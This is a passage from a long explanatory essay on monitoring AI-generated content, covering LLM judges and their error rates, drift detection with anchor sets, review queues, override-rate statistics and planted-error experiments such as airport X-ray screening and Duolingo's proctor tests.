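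A judge is more useful for noticing change. If the true error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, the share of texts that the example judge marks as wrong rises from 6.5 to 8 per cent. With 10,000 texts a day, that share varies by chance by only about 0.25 points, so a control chart would normally raise an alert the next day. The weekly audit would have only an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same change. It is sensible to run the judge on every text to find changes quickly, and to use the audit to measure the actual error rate.

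Pinterest does something similar on a larger scale. Its judge labels between 10,000 and 100,000 sampled posts a day for each of three example policies, which is enough to detect weekly changes of 5 to 6.5 per cent relative to the average. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but corrects it when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate or when the judge's bias becomes large enough to look like a real trend.

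### What judges get wrong

AI judges can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge assessed GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Human raters considered 28 per cent of the answers wrong, and the judge rejected 38 per cent, often because a correct answer was not specific enough. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models' answers respect human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. One of them, Fanar, missed at least 14 violations for every false flag when its instructions contained no examples.

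Omissions are particularly hard for AI judges to detect. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by one known error and measured how well eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't make detection good enough to use. Listing the facts in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still found only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of complete notes.

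A judge for the product texts should therefore work through the data sheet line by line. A judge asked only a general question, such as "is anything missing?", would probably overlook many absent safety warnings.

Judges do much better when they have a known answer to compare against. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge checked whether reported software flaws matched known evidence of a flaw, and it agreed with two experts on 48 of 50 reports. Checking a kettle's capacity against a data sheet is a similar task, unlike deciding whether the kettle is "ideal for small kitchens".

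Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because different models make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a specialised judging model had made with high confidence. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

### When the judge changes

A judge's accuracy can also change after launch. If the vendor updates the judge model, it may mark more texts as wrong even though the texts have not changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes distinguishing changes in the judge from changes in the texts with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the judge reassesses at intervals. Since neither the items nor the labels change, a shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a similar test after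 every change of provider, model version or settings, and pausing or returning to the old version if reliability falls substantially.

An anchor set doesn't reveal every problem. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people when the cases change. For example, a judge that does well on kettles may do badly on the insurance policies that a shop starts selling in June, and an anchor set from May won't include any policies. People therefore also need to keep checking new texts. Netflix has people rate about 300 new explanations a week during its experiments and retunes the judge if agreement falls too far. Pinterest uses both methods, sending a random part of each day's sample to people and periodically retesting the judge on a reference set.

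Replacing the writing model can also make the correction wrong. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains valid when the error rate changes, provided that s and f stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when s and f differ between two models. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but both judges assessed Qwen's answers much more reliably than Gemma's. When the correction used the same s and f for both models, it put Gemma 22 or 33 points behind Qwen, depending on the judge.

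Similarly, an operator that reuses last month's s and f after a model update could mistake an improvement for a decline. Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, worked better. It starts from a human audit of the model being measured and adjusts the result using the judge's verdicts on a larger set, giving them less weight if the judge is poor. On the biology questions, it correctly ranked the better model higher but overstated its lead as about 14 points.

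### Flags on single texts

An alert about the whole system and a flag on a single text require different responses. If the weekly audit finds 16 wrong texts among 390, the service is probably publishing about 400 wrong texts a day, far more than the audit can correct. The operator has to pause the system, roll it back to an earlier prompt or model version, or order a larger audit. A flag sends one text to an editor and leaves the system running.

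Suppose that 200 of the day's 10,000 texts are wrong. A judge or some other check flags 80 per cent of the wrong texts and 15 per cent of the good ones. The review queue then contains 1,630 texts, 160 wrong and 1,470 good, so about 10 per cent of the queue is wrong. The other 40 wrong texts never reach an editor.

Checking the queue takes 27 hours at one minute per text, and one editor can check about 500 texts in a full day. With only one editor, the service will have 1,130 unchecked texts after the first day and more than 5,600 after five days. It must then delay them, publish them unread or flag fewer texts. The table compares the flag with a broader and a stricter one.

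| Share of wrong / good texts flagged | Texts in queue | Share of queue that is wrong | Hours of review | Wrong texts that no editor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 30% | 3,120 | 6% | 52 | 20 |
| 80% / 15% | 1,630 | 10% | 27 | 40 |
| 60% / 4% | 512 | 23% | 9 | 80 |

With one editor, the strictest flag is probably the best choice, although it misses the most errors. The broader flags only help if someone reads the texts they mark.

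Even then, nine out of ten texts in the 1,630-text queue need no correction. Editors may come to expect this and read less carefully, a problem known as alert fatigue. Gaube and colleagues note that people struggle to stay vigilant during long periods of passive monitoring. Operators can plant errors in the queue to measure the share that editors catch, and use that rate to estimate how many of the 160 wrong texts get corrected.

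The length of the queue is a poor measure of the system's error rate. If the number of wrong texts doubles to 400, the queue grows only from 1,630 to 1,760, because most of the texts in it are still good. The number of wrong texts that no editor sees also doubles, to 80, so the audit sample has to include unflagged texts.

### An owner, a deadline and a default action

Every alert needs an owner, who is the person responsible for responding. It also needs a deadline and a default action, which takes effect if nobody responds in time. The product-text service might set these rules:

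| Alert | Owner | Deadline | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text's numbers don't match the data sheet | Editor on duty | 4 hours | Keep the text unpublished |
| The judge marks far more texts as wrong, but its verdicts on the anchor set are unchanged | Engineer on call | 1 hour | Restore the previous prompt and model version |
| The judge's verdicts on the anchor set change | Engineer who maintains the judge | 1 day | Restore the previous judge |
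| The weekly audit finds 13 or more errors in 390 texts | Head of content | 1 day | Audit another 390 texts |

The response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The audit has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each week, so it will produce two or three a year even if nothing changes. A second audit is therefore a reasonable first step, since pausing the whole service each time would be expensive for the shops. Netflix can drop a doubtful explanation because members can still watch the film without it. A missing safety warning is more serious, and the service should hold back any text that lacks one until an editor has read it.

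Naming one owner avoids the risk that two people will each leave oversight to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their oversight framework to hiring, where two people were formally responsible for overseeing the system.

At Pinterest, the monitoring software pages an on-call owner when the weekly figure moves by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect. Staff initially treat a sudden rise as suspect. They have the judge label the same posts again and send the posts that most affected the result to policy experts. If the judge's errors caused the rise, staff re-estimate its error rates and correct the figures for the affected days.

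A monitoring system can also detect a problem without flagging it as a failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used simulated conversations to study an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug, usually in how the agent handled the customer's confirmation of an order. None of these notes triggered a failure, because the developers had based the quality gate, the automatic check that decides whether a conversation fails, only on missing replies, crashes and a few fixed rules. In one batch of 100 conversations, a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects and the gate reported none. The correction formula doesn't help here because a measured rate of zero gives an estimate of zero or less. The simulations deliberately included many difficult conversations, so the gate might have missed fewer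 problems among ordinary customers, but the judge's notes still would not have triggered a failure.

There is little evidence on how many organisations plan how to handle their alerts. The NIST workshops, held online in April and May 2025, are the closest thing to a survey. Rao and colleagues list 33 experts from US federal agencies at the first, 26 from universities, civil society and industry at the second, and 157 people at the third, although they also give a total of more than 250. Staff took notes but did not record the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme.

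Participants said they lacked guidance on responding to incidents and flaws. They remarked that plans for handling anomalies were unclear and asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Some also wanted agreed thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. Rao and colleagues don't count how many people held each view, so we can't tell from the workshops what share of operators lack a plan. But NIST invited people to the two smaller workshops for their knowledge of the subject, and operators with less monitoring experience are unlikely to be better prepared.

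## What an override rate measures, in theory

In April 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on managing the statistical models that banks use for lending, pricing and risk. The Federal Reserve published it as *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which banks know as SR 11-7, and the OCC (2011) issued the same text. The supervisors treat an override as a sign that the model has limitations or isn't performing as intended. They ask banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides perform. If the override rate is high, or if overrides consistently improve the results, the model often "needs revision or redevelopment".

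The passage has no matching advice about a low rate, so a bank could easily take a falling one as good news.

The supervisors replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, still recommends monitoring models and using feedback from the people who work with them, but it has no passage on overrides, and supervisors won't criticize banks merely for not following it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI. SR 11-7 wouldn't have covered a system that writes product texts either, because it applied only to models with quantitative outputs. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), mentions a plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

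Data protection authorities have raised concerns about both high and low override rates. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a frequent need for intervention as evidence of a deficient design, and advises against using such a system until its operator has dealt with the risks. The UK Information Commissioner's Office says in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they really assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as "solely automated", which UK law restricts when the decisions seriously affect people.

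These two readings are compatible, because an override rate depends on both the system and its reviewers.

### The three quantities behind the rate

Suppose editors review a queue of product texts. Let e be the error rate in the queue, c the catch rate (the share of wrong texts that the editors override) and f the false override rate (the share of correct texts that they override). Wrong texts make up a share e of the queue, so the editors' justified overrides amount to e × c. Correct texts make up the remaining 1 − e, so needless overrides amount to (1 − e) × f. The override rate r is the sum:

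r = e·c + (1 − e)·f

Suppose that 10 per cent of the texts in the queue are wrong, as in the earlier example, and that the editors catch 80 per cent of the errors and needlessly change 2 per cent of the correct texts. Among 10,000 reviewed texts, they override 800 of the 1,000 wrong ones and 180 of the 9,000 correct ones. The override rate is 9.8 per cent, and the service publishes 200 wrong texts that an editor has approved.

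A few months later the rate is about 5.1 per cent. The model may have improved, so that only 4 per cent of the texts are now wrong. The editors then override 320 wrong texts and 192 correct ones, and miss 80 errors. But the rate would also be 5.1 per cent if the model were no better and the catch rate had dropped to 33 per cent. In that case the editors override 330 wrong texts and 180 correct ones, and miss 670 errors.

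With 500 reviewed texts a day, the override rate typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance alone. A control chart would therefore soon show that the fall was real, but it couldn't show which explanation was right, even with years of data.

The false override rate matters more as the system gets better. If only 1 per cent of texts are wrong, the editors override 80 wrong texts and 198 correct ones in every 10,000, so about 70 per cent of their overrides are needless. If the error rate then halves, the override rate falls only from 2.8 to 2.4 per cent. An operator who kept revising the model until overrides became rare might end up adapting it to the editors' tastes.

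### Other reasons why the rate may fall

Each row of the table changes one thing about the same queue. The last column shows how many wrong texts the service publishes for every 10,000 texts that used to go to an editor.

| What happens | e | c | f | Override rate | Wrong texts published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 200 |
| The model improves, or its task gets easier | 4% | 80% | 2% | 5.1% | 80 |
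| Editors read less carefully | 10% | 33% | 2% | 5.1% | 670 |
| Errors become subtler | 10% | 50% | 2% | 6.8% | 500 |
| Editors make fewer needless changes | 10% | 80% | 1% | 8.9% | 200 |
| Overriding becomes slow or costly | 10% | 40% | 1% | 4.9% | 600 |
| The riskiest fifth of the texts skips review | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 680 |

The task gets easier if, for example, the shops send many kettles and few insurance policies. Fewer errors reach buyers that month, but the model hasn't improved, and errors will rise again when the shops send more insurance policies. Separate override rates for each product category would show that the model is no better.

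Errors can become subtler even if their number stays the same. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 wrong texts have an obvious mistake, such as a capacity that contradicts the data sheet, and the editors catch 95 per cent of these. The other 200 have a subtle mistake, such as a missing warning, and the editors catch 20 per cent. This gives the overall catch rate of 80 per cent. If a new version of the model makes 400 obvious mistakes and 600 subtle ones, the editors will catch only 500 of the 1,000, even though they read just as carefully.

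A style guide might persuade editors to stop rewriting sentences that were already fine. This would lower the override rate by improving the editors' work rather than the model's.

An editor may also notice an error and let it pass. If the service starts requiring a written justification for every override, and editors make only half the overrides they would have made before, both c and f will halve. Managers who discourage overrides, as some did in the Polish job centres, have a similar effect. The ICO advises organisations to make sure reviewers feel confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system, and adds that written policies and training aren't enough to create that confidence.

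Reviewers' own interests may affect which errors they override. The FDIC's 2017 version of the 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* warns that people are less likely to challenge a model's result when it benefits them. For example, a loan officer on commission has much more reason to contest a wrong rejection than a wrong approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends against having an AI agent overseen by someone who benefits when its work is approved.

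The rate can also change because different texts go to review. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 texts come from a risky category in which 30 per cent are wrong, while 5 per cent of the rest are wrong. To save time, the service starts publishing the risky texts unread. The override rate falls to 5.9 per cent because editors now review only the other 8,000, but the service publishes 600 wrong texts from the risky category and another 80 that the editors miss. If it had stopped reviewing the 8,000 safer texts instead, the override rate would have risen to 25 per cent with no change in the model.

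Finally, a rate doesn't measure volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output, gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency will make 50 per cent more harmful approvals.

An operator can separate some of these causes with data it already has. If software assigns texts to editors at random throughout the day, the error rate should not change from hour to hour except by chance. If overrides fall from 10 per cent in the first hour to 5 per cent in the last, the editors must be responsible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a similar use of acceptance rates to detect fatigue. The comparison won't reveal a decline that affects all the editors all day, as might happen if they have slowly come to trust the model.

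### When checking less is reasonable

If the model really has improved, editors should probably spend less time on each text, and their catch rate will then fall too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how far it should fall. He treats checking as a search. If a text contains an error, the probability of finding it within V minutes is

c = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first minutes of reading are the most productive. Repairing an error takes R minutes, and a missed error costs someone D minutes later on.

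The reviewer should continue as long as another minute of reading saves more than a minute on average. After V minutes, the share of texts that still contain an unfound error is e·exp(−V/κ). Another minute finds about 1/κ of those errors, and each find saves D − R minutes. The reviewer should therefore stop when

e·exp(−V/κ) = κ/(D − R)

The left side is the share of texts whose errors the reviewer misses. The right side does not depend on e. So when the model improves, reviewers who know the error rate and respond to it sensibly will work faster but let through the same number of errors. The published texts become more accurate only once e falls below κ/(D − R), at which point checking is no longer worthwhile and the reviewers should stop.

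In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600. The threshold is then 5/590, or 0.85 per cent. The table applies these figures to error rates of 10 and 4 per cent and leaves out false overrides.

| Error rate | What the reviewer believes | Reading time per text | Catch rate | Override rate | Missed errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
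| 10% | 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 9.2% | 85 |
| 4% | 4% | 7.8 minutes | 79% | 3.2% | 85 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 1.5% | 847 |

A drop in the catch rate from 92 to 79 per cent is harmless here because it follows a real improvement. A reviewer who wrongly believes that only 1 per cent of texts contain errors saves about 12 minutes per text once repairs are included. But the extra missed errors lose more time than that later, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes per text. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would waste only 7 minutes.

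The threshold depends heavily on how much time a missed error wastes. If it wasted 60 minutes instead of 600, the threshold would be 10 per cent, and it would not be worth checking a queue in which 10 per cent of the texts are wrong. Often the reviewer is not the person who loses that time. An editor who is paid by the text and never hears from buyers may have good personal reasons to check far less than the shops would want.

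Lijo makes the fairly strong assumptions that each text has at most one error that matters and that the reviewer decides on a reading time in advance. With other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, the number of missed errors is no longer exactly constant. The conclusion that too much trust makes work faster but no more accurate holds for any pattern of finding errors. Lijo tested this conclusion on AI reviewers but not on people. The AI reviewers checked far fewer figures and missed more errors when he told them that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were.

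People may also struggle to maintain the level of care the model calls for. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It also cites a theoretical result by Bastani and Cachon that keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as an AI system becomes more accurate. So even editors who intend to read just as carefully may catch a smaller share of errors after the AI system improves.

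Too much checking also slows work down, which is easiest to see with agents. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) modelled multi-step tasks, such as online shopping and image editing, in which a person could confirm the agent's progress at various points. Completion times were shortest with an intermediate number of confirmations. With very few, mistakes went unnoticed for several steps and took a long time to undo, while confirming nearly every step was itself slow.

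Before reviewers stop checking altogether, someone has to establish that the error rate is below the threshold. In Lijo's example, establishing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 352 carefully audited texts without an error. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, so an operator who can tolerate only one error in 10,000 texts would need about 30,000 error-free audits.

### Working back to the error rate

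The formula for the override rate can be rearranged to give the error rate. Since r = f + e(c − f),

e = (r − f) / (c − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, applied to editors instead of the model judge. With the starting values, it gives (0.098 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.10, the true rate.

The values of c and f must be current. Suppose the catch rate has fallen to 33 per cent, but the operator still uses last year's 80 per cent. With an override rate of 5.1 per cent, the formula gives an error rate of 4 per cent instead of 10. The operator would conclude that the model had improved, and the statistical correction would make that conclusion look well supported.

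To measure the catch rate, the operator can plant known errors in the editors' normal work and count how many they override. Software has to withdraw any accepted errors before shoppers see them and exclude all planted texts from the ordinary override rate. The EDPS's checklist includes running such tests, provided they harm nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

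The major weakness of planted errors is that they may be easier to notice than real ones. Take the model that makes 400 obvious mistakes and 600 subtle ones. If the operator plants only obvious mistakes, the measured catch rate will be 95 per cent, while the real one is 50 per cent. The formula then gives an error rate of 5.2 per cent, about half the true figure.

Re-reviewing real texts avoids this problem. A second person checks a random sample of texts that the editors accepted and another of texts they overrode, in the original wording and without knowing what the editors decided. Let a be the share of accepted texts that turn out to be wrong, and j the share of overrides that turn out to be justified. Then

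e = r·j + (1 − r)·a

c = r·j / e

f = r·(1 − j) / (1 − e)

An operator can calculate the catch rate and the false override rate without planting errors. Suppose the override rate is 5.1 per cent, 65 per cent of overrides were justified and 7.1 per cent of accepted texts are wrong. The error rate is then 3.3 + 6.7 = 10 per cent, the catch rate is 3.3/10, or 33 per cent, and the false override rate is about 2 per cent.

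Re-reviewing the sample of accepted texts is more useful than re-reviewing the overrides. In 400 accepted texts, the second reviewer would find about 3 errors if the model had improved and about 28 if the editors had stopped reading closely. The overrides would hardly help distinguish these explanations, because roughly 60 to 65 per cent of them are justified in both cases. Yet many organisations might look at the overrides first, since the editors have already marked them. The EDPS's checklist includes both an analysis of all overrides and a sample of the decision logs with different kinds of outcomes.

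| Measurement | What it gives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Catch rate | Real errors may be harder to notice |
| Blind re-review of accepted texts | Errors that the editors missed | The second reviewer may miss them too |
| Blind re-review of overridden texts | Needless overrides | The two reviewers may merely differ in taste |

The second reviewer needs more time than the editors had, or better information. Someone who reads the same text at the same speed will miss many of the same errors, so the estimate of e will be too low. With planted errors, the operator at least knows the right answer. It therefore makes sense to use both methods and to investigate any large difference between their catch rates.

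### How precise the estimate is

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how uncertainty about c and f affects the result. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimated error rate is

[r(1 − r)/n + e²·c(1 − c)/m + (1 − e)²·f(1 − f)/k] / (c − f)²

where n is the number of reviewed texts, m the number of planted errors and k the number of correct texts used to measure f. Suppose these are 10,000, 100 and 400. With a catch rate of 80 per cent, the operator can estimate an error rate of 10 per cent to within about 2 percentage points. If the catch rate falls to 33 per cent, the margin grows to about 5 points. The estimate becomes less precise just as the editors become less reliable, because their decisions then carry less information about which texts are wrong.

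If the editors override correct and wrong texts equally often, c − f is zero and the formula is undefined. When the two rates are nearly equal, the estimate becomes unstable, as Fiedler notes for model judges.

Measuring f on too few cases can make the estimate imprecise even when reviewers are good. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study. Their correction reduced the estimated share with HIV from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of the uncertainty arose because researchers had measured the test's false positives on only 32 people without HIV.

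To find out whether the editors have stopped catching errors, the operator can plant a hundred errors and measure the catch rate directly, without the full formula. The result is accurate to within 8 or 9 points, which is easily enough to distinguish 80 from 33 per cent.

An ordinary audit of the model's texts, before any editor changes them, also sets a limit on the catch rate. Justified overrides can't exceed all overrides, so e·c is at most r, and

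c ≤ r / e

If an audit of the queue finds that 10 per cent of the texts are wrong and the editors override 5.1 per cent, the editors are catching at most 51 per cent of the errors. They may well be catching fewer, since some of their overrides are probably needless. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on human review in software security, recommends the same comparison and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing".

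A short run of texts without overrides can easily occur by chance. If 2 per cent of texts are wrong and an editor catches 80 per cent of the errors, the editor has about a one in five chance of finding no errors in 100 texts. At those rates, chance is no longer a plausible explanation after 500 texts without an override. But without an audit, even a long run of zeros sets no limit on the true error rate, as Zhang and colleagues note about their coffee-ordering agent's quality gate.

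### What reversals on appeal can prove

An operator who doesn't know the catch rate can still use overrides to work out the minimum number of errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) develop this idea for social media in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. All three work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Their paper is theoretical and reports no data from Meta or any other platform.

When a platform restores a post on appeal, it concedes that it was wrong to remove it. The number of wrongful removals must therefore be at least as large as the number of successful appeals, after subtracting any that the platform granted by mistake. If D is the number of removals, R the number of reversals and ε the share of reversals that weren't genuine concessions, then

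share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − ε) × R / D

Suppose a platform promises that at most 3 per cent of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals (4.7 per cent) on appeal. The promise allows at most 30,000 wrongful removals, so the platform has missed its target unless at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2 per cent) were themselves mistaken. It can publish that figure and let readers judge whether so many mistaken reversals are likely.

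Appeals are normally a poor guide to a system's error rate because the people who appeal aren't typical. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating only a minimum number of errors. If few people appeal, R will be small and the minimum will be far below the true number, but still valid. For the same reason, the platform needn't wait for all the appeals. It can report a missed target as soon as reversals pass the limit, which in the example happens after about 64 per cent of the eventual 47,000.

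The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Every reversal must concern one of the million removals, and no removal may count twice. Comparing December's reversals with December's removals would break this rule, because some of the appeals concern posts removed in November.
- The person deciding the appeal must have the same evidence and apply the same rules as at the first decision. If a user supplies new information, or the platform restores posts whenever it is in doubt, a reversal doesn't show that the removal was wrong at the time.
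- The platform must have set its target in advance, for this particular group of removals. A long-term average of 3 per cent could still be on track after one bad month.

"Wrong" here means wrong by the platform's own rules. Agarwal and colleagues expect mismatched records to be the most common reason for an apparent breach, and they recommend ruling this out before blaming the moderation system. For example, a database of restored posts might include posts that the platform restored in bulk after a software fault.

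They apply similar reasoning to posts that the platform wrongly left up. If it removed a million posts and later took down another 140,000 after confirmed reports from users, it initially caught at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 88 per cent, of the posts that broke the rules. The million must include removals by every team and system that enforces those rules, or the calculated maximum will be too low.

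The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to set such targets. It does require them to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy, but Agarwal and colleagues note that it doesn't define "accuracy" and requires platforms to report only results. A platform could define accuracy as the share of removals that nobody successfully appealed, and comparing that figure with the number of reversals would be circular because the figure is already based on successful appeals.

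To find out whether it met its target, the platform should compare an audit of its removals with the target directly. Using the audit to set a limit on reversals would not detect a decline in quality. Suppose the platform estimated from a random sample that there were at most 40,000 wrongful removals, and raised an alert if reversals exceeded that number. If wrongful removals doubled, a sound audit would find roughly twice as many, and the limit would rise along with the reversals. Genuine reversals can exceed the audit's upper limit only if that limit is below the true number of wrongful removals. With a sound 97.5 per cent limit, this happens at most 2.5 per cent of the time, however bad the moderation. An alert would therefore point to a faulty audit or mismatched records.

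Reversals within the error budget prove nothing about quality, because the unappealed removals could contain any number of mistakes. In some cases the comparison could never have found a breach. For example, if users can appeal only 2 per cent of removals, reversals can't exceed a 3 per cent budget even if every removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such cases as uninformative, using a rule chosen before they see the data.

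A platform can also lower the number of reversals by granting fewer appeals. If it rejected half of the appeals it now grants, reversals would fall from 47,000 to 23,500, within the budget of 30,000. The platform would still wrongly remove just as many posts, but it would restore fewer of them.

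## Experiments that plant errors in reviewers' work

Planting known errors in reviewers' work measures their catch rate. That rate means little without the false override rate (how often they override correct items), because an editor who rejected every text would catch every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring both. A good test therefore also includes items that the operator knows to be correct.

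### False images in airport X-ray screening

The method became established in airport security. Guns and bombs almost never appear in bags, so screeners' record of real finds shows very little about how many they would miss. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addressed this at passenger checkpoints. One of its advisers dated the idea to about ten years earlier. Software adds the X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener notices a weapon and presses a button, the software shows whether it was fake. If the screener misses a fake, the conveyor belt stops and a message appears.

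In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests, which 728 screeners took at a European airport over four years. About 3 per cent of bags contained a fake item, and the screeners knew about the programme. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the X-ray machines. Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fake ones.

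Screeners who found more of the fakes also found more of the real items. Scoring one standard deviation above average on the fakes was associated with nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a typical screener's pass rate from 79 to about 85 per cent. The scores are therefore useful for comparing people or periods, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would find.

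A score is also unreliable if it is based on too few tests. With about 100 fakes per person, roughly 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, and the rest was chance. The airport needed over 200 fakes per person on average to reach 80 per cent, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend before a score affects someone's job. If errors were planted at the airport's rate, an editor who reads 500 product texts a day would see 100 of them in about seven working days.

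The screeners in these tests did not see an AI verdict. Reviewers who do see one can also make mistakes by trusting it.

### Duolingo's fake cheating signals

Duolingo, a language-learning company, runs an English test that people take remotely. An AI model analyses the rhythm of their typing and raises a signal if they seem to be copying from another source. A proctor then watches the recording. The proctor should accept the signal only if the recording contains independent evidence of cheating, and should otherwise reject it, which counts as an override.

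Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, describe two experiments. In each, the company attached fake signals to 170 real exam sessions in which the model had raised no signal and proctors had found no misconduct. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiments couldn't affect anyone's result. The proctors didn't know that any of the signals were fake.

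In the first experiment, from 30 January to 13 February 2025, proctors rejected 50 per cent of the fake signals and upheld the rest as valid accusations.

On 28 March, Duolingo removed "irregular typing patterns" from the list of suspicious behaviours in its guidelines and added the presence of an external resource. It also told proctors not to uphold a signal unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. Removing typing patterns may have mattered because the signal itself is about typing, so a proctor could have used the same typing to confirm it. In the second experiment, from 15 to 31 July, proctors rejected 71 per cent of the fake signals.

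The improvement differed by the test taker's nationality. The percentages here and above are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between proctors.

| Test takers | Sessions (first, second experiment) | Fakes rejected, old guidelines | Fakes rejected, new guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian or French | 25, 30 | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 28, 17 | 18% | 71% |
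| Indian | 15, 19 | 40% | 58% |

Under the old guidelines, proctors upheld about 82 per cent of the fake signals against Chinese test takers and 32 per cent of those against the Western group. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Under the new guidelines, the remaining gap between the Chinese and Western groups could be due to chance, but proctors were still significantly less likely to reject a fake signal against an Indian test taker than against a Western one.

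Only the rise for Chinese test takers was statistically significant. In their discussion, Belzak and colleagues also call the Western rise significant, but they report a p-value of 0.104 for it, well above the usual limit of 0.05. With so few sessions in each group, the experiments could easily have missed real changes. The researchers suggest that the differences may arise because most proctors come from the Americas and Europe, but they didn't test this.

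It's also unclear how much of the overall rise the guidelines caused, because the two experiments took place months apart with different sessions, and Duolingo had changed the test's visual design in between. All three authors work for Duolingo, though the finding that its proctors upheld half of the fake accusations reflects poorly on the company.

### Why proctors rejected more genuine signals

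Duolingo also recorded how often proctors rejected signals that the model had actually raised, which included both correct signals and false alarms. This ordinary override rate rose from 9 per cent under the old guidelines to 13 per cent under the new ones.

An operator who saw only this rise might conclude that the model had got worse. But the fake signals provide an estimate of the catch rate, so we can use the override formula to check. Suppose proctors never rejected a valid signal and found fakes exactly as easy to spot as real false alarms. The share of signals that were false is then the override rate divided by the catch rate:

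- Old guidelines: 9/50 = 18 per cent.
- New guidelines: 13/71 = 18 per cent.

The model may not have changed. If so, 180 of every 1,000 genuine signals would have been false in both periods, and proctors would have rejected 90 of them under the old guidelines and 128 under the new ones. The override rate would have risen by almost half because the proctors had improved, and they would have upheld false signals against 38 fewer people per 1,000 signals.

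The paper's abstract describes the extra rejections as a drawback of the new guidelines, part of a trade-off between false accusations and missed cheating. If the share of false signals stayed at 18 per cent, there was no such drawback. But other explanations fit equally well. For example, the share could have fallen to 15 per cent while proctors began to reject about 3 per cent of valid signals, which would also give an override rate of 13 per cent. Belzak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the extra signals rejected were false alarms or real cheating.

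The assumption that proctors reject fakes as often as real false alarms is also doubtful. Duolingo attached the fakes to ordinary sessions, for which the detection model had typically put the chance of copying at about 0.2 per cent. A real false alarm comes from a session in which the typing looked like copying, perhaps because the person paused and looked around a lot, so proctors probably find it harder to reject. If they rejected real false alarms only half as often as fakes, about 36 per cent of signals would have been false. That share would still be nearly the same in both periods, so the conclusion that the model may not have changed requires only that the fakes were equally realistic both times.

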